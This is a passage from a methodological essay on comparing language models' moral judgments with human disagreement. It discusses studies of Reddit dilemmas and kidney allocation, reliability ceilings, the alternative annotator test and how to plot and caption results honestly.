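For a yes-or-no question, both distances reduce to the difference between two shares. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues used this difference on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. The dilemmas came with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to make models less likely to recognise them, and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never identified as coming from the forum. They then asked each of ten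 models about each dilemma once for every human judgment it had received.

The average difference was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Models came close to people when at least 90 percent of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and to 0.30 for the council of models.

Chance explains only part of this. With 32 judgments on each side, a model that exactly matched the population of commenters would still be off by about 0.10 on an evenly divided dilemma and by 0.04 on one where 95 percent agree.

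Most of the pattern probably comes from models giving the same answer nearly every time. A model that always sided with the majority would miss by 0.05 when 95 percent of people agree, but by 0.45 when 55 percent do. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often defaulted to one verdict on the most divisive dilemmas. So a close match on easy dilemmas shows that a model can pick the popular side, but isn't evidence that the model reproduces human disagreement.

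The researchers also tried telling models which values to consider, drawn at random and weighted by how often people mention each value on that topic. They report that this improved alignment by 64.3 percent. The result is promising, but the method gives the model information about human disagreement, so it can't show that the model would produce such variety unaided.

### Choosing between two patients

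In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement and indecision in choices between two patients who need the same kidney. According to a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), Hadi Hosseini led the study, and the team presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The models studied date from 2024 and 2025.

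In one experiment, people and models answered the same 14 questions about patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient 17.31 percent of the time. Each model answered the full set 60 times, and the share of answers favoring the patient it chose less often ranged from 0.24 percent (Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 840 answers) to 6.19 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

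When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90 percent of people usually chose the same patient, and the models chose that patient too. In several of the scenarios that divided people, though, most models preferred the patient whom most people rejected, so the models' choices weren't simply an exaggeration of the human majority's.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, people used it across most questions, but models hardly ever did. Other wordings, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference overall. So the lack of a way to express doubt doesn't fully explain the models' decisiveness.

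Researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human decisions, and the models began to choose to flip a coin. But training changed how often they flipped more than how well their flips matched people's. More than 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. A comparison that pooled all the questions could still have found a good match in the total number of flips. Researchers should therefore calculate the distance for each question and then average the distances.

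Critics sometimes object that it is unfair to compare many answers from one model with single answers from many people, because a decisive person asked the same question 60 times might also pick the same patient every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are studying what happens when many users consult the same system, so its repeated answers are the relevant ones. They say they aren't treating the model as a population. The reply seems right, but it limits the study's conclusion to the claim that a single model is a poor substitute for a varied group of decision-makers. Whether any individual person is less consistent than the model remains untested.

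### More than one human sample

All of these tests rely on human data, and some problems can't be fixed without more of it. For example, it takes several surveys to measure how much the human average would change with a different group of people. The single-case formula works for this too, with whole surveys in place of people.

The beneficence scale has at least three human averages: 3.65 from the 282 people, 3.75 from an earlier survey of 960, and 3.88 from Latin America. Their average is 3.76 and their standard deviation is 0.115. The expected range for another survey's average is therefore

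3.76 ± 4.30 × 0.115 × √(1 + 1/3), or 3.19 to 4.33

The multiplier of 4.30 is so large because there are only three surveys. If ten surveys varied by the same amount, the range would extend only 0.27 points on each side. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral would be inside the three-survey range. This calculation treats the surveys as a random sample from a larger set, which these three aren't, but it comes closer to answering the question most readers have than an interval from one survey does.

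New surveys should also test people with the same procedure as the models. On the Oxford scale, people see labels only for 1, 4 and 7, whereas the models see all seven options and explain their reasoning before they answer. A fairer survey would divide the same six wordings among its participants and ask them to explain their reasoning before answering.

### Split-half agreement as a ceiling

Human averages contain noise, so even a perfect model wouldn't match them exactly. Researchers can estimate this noise by splitting the sample randomly in half and comparing the two halves' average ratings, as Dillion and colleagues did.

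If the halves' averages correlate at r, the estimated reliability of the full sample is 2r / (1 + r). The highest correlation we'd expect from a perfect model is the square root of that reliability. With r = 0.80, the reliability is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94. A model with a correlation of 0.90 is then doing very well, though it might look less impressive against a maximum of 1.00.

The same method gives a minimum expected error. In Dillion and colleagues' data, the halves differed by 0.23 points on average. The full sample is twice as large as each half, and a perfect model adds no sampling error of its own, so it should miss the full sample's average by about half as much, or 0.12 points. An average error of 0.5 would be about four times what chance alone would explain.

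Both halves come from the same recruitment and answer the same wording, so the ceiling doesn't include error from either source.

### Scoring people exactly as the models are scored

A model's distance from the human average is more informative when compared with an ordinary person's distance. To make the comparison fair, the researcher leaves one person out, averages everyone else's answers, and compares both the model and the omitted person with that average. Otherwise the person would have an advantage, because their own answer would pull the average toward them.

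The alternative annotator test turns this into a formal procedure. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed it, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, for researchers who want a model to label data in place of human annotators. The test needs at least three human annotators, and Calderon et al. recommend 50 to 100 items, each answered by several annotators.

Suppose three people rate an act 3, 4 and 6, and the model rates it 4. If we leave out the person who answered 6, the others' answers are 3 and 4. The model's typical distance from them (the square root of the average squared difference) is 0.7 points and the omitted person's is 2.5, so the model wins. It also wins against the person who answered 3, and ties with the person who answered 4, which counts in favour of both.

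The researcher repeats this for every item. For each person j, the results are a share ρᶠ of items where the model did at least as well as the person, and a share ρʰ where the person did at least as well as the model. A paired t-test then checks whether

ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 when the people were experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. If the model beats at least half of the people in these tests, it passes.

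Testing each person separately creates a multiple-comparisons problem, and the tests also depend on one another, because each person's answers help to determine everyone else's scores. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5 percent even when tests are dependent. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with

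0.05 × k / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m))

With three people, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The model wins the comparison with the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and every comparison with a smaller p-value. If the p-values were 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the model would beat all three people without the correction but none with it. The correction is appropriately cautious because it makes it harder to claim that a model is as good as a person.

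Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, mostly for language tasks such as judging the tone of restaurant reviews. On nine of them, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. On a dataset about emotional support for young queer people, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

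The test has a serious limitation for moral surveys. A theorem in the paper implies that, with ratings, a model that always gives the average human answer does at least as well as every person on every item. In the survey about lying to a friend, a model that always answers 4 would get a perfect score, even though the total variation distance between its answers and people's is 0.80. The test therefore shows whether a model predicts the group's answers as well as one of its members does, but not whether it reproduces their disagreement. Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and call for other methods on inherently subjective tasks.

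Individual tests also need enough items per person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, which left the individual tests severely underpowered, so the study reported the average of ρᶠ across people instead. A nine-item moral questionnaire would have the same problem, and the same solution would work, preferably with an interval from bootstrapping by participant.

Comparing a model with very few people gives a coarse result. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used three graduate students to check a model that graded answers to 74 questions of one type and 72 of another. With three people, a model can beat none, one, two or all of them, so one person's result can decide whether it passes.

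The allowance ε also needs a different justification here. When a model replaces paid annotators, it makes sense to accept slightly worse labels because they cost less. A study of how closely a model's moral judgments match people's has no such saving, so researchers should justify ε as they would any other equivalence margin.

### Drawing an honest band plot

A better plot would show the whole scale, from 1 to 7, because a magnified axis makes small gaps look large. It would include both the human band and the paler strip for the individual range. If there are several human samples, the plot would give each one its own point and interval, in the same format as the models, so that readers could see how far apart groups of people are.

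Every model would have an error bar that includes variation between wordings. A small histogram beside each name would show how often the model gave each answer, with the human histogram at the top for comparison. The models would be ordered by size or release date.

A second panel would show the gap between each model and the human average, with a 90 percent interval around each gap and dotted lines at both ends of the equivalence margin. A model is close enough to the human average if its whole interval lies between the lines. Readers would use this panel instead of checking whether a model's point touches the strip.

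For the beneficence scores in the Greatest Good Benchmark, the caption might read:

> **Impartial beneficence in 14 language models and 282 people.** Scores are averages over five statements (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree). The dark strip is the 95 percent confidence interval for the average of 282 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most individuals score outside it. The pale strip is the range expected to contain 95 percent of individual scores. Model bars are 95 percent confidence intervals based on 30 prompts (five statements in six wordings), each run ten times at temperature 0.5. In the lower panel, bars are 90 percent intervals for the gap between model and people, and dotted lines mark a margin of 0.5 points, which we chose after seeing the data. We tested 15 models and left out one whose answers varied too much. We did not correct for multiple comparisons.

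This is long for a caption, and the admission about the margin is a little embarrassing, but readers need it to judge the result. The caption should also state how many answers were refusals and whether the averages included them. Only Marraffini and colleagues could add those details.
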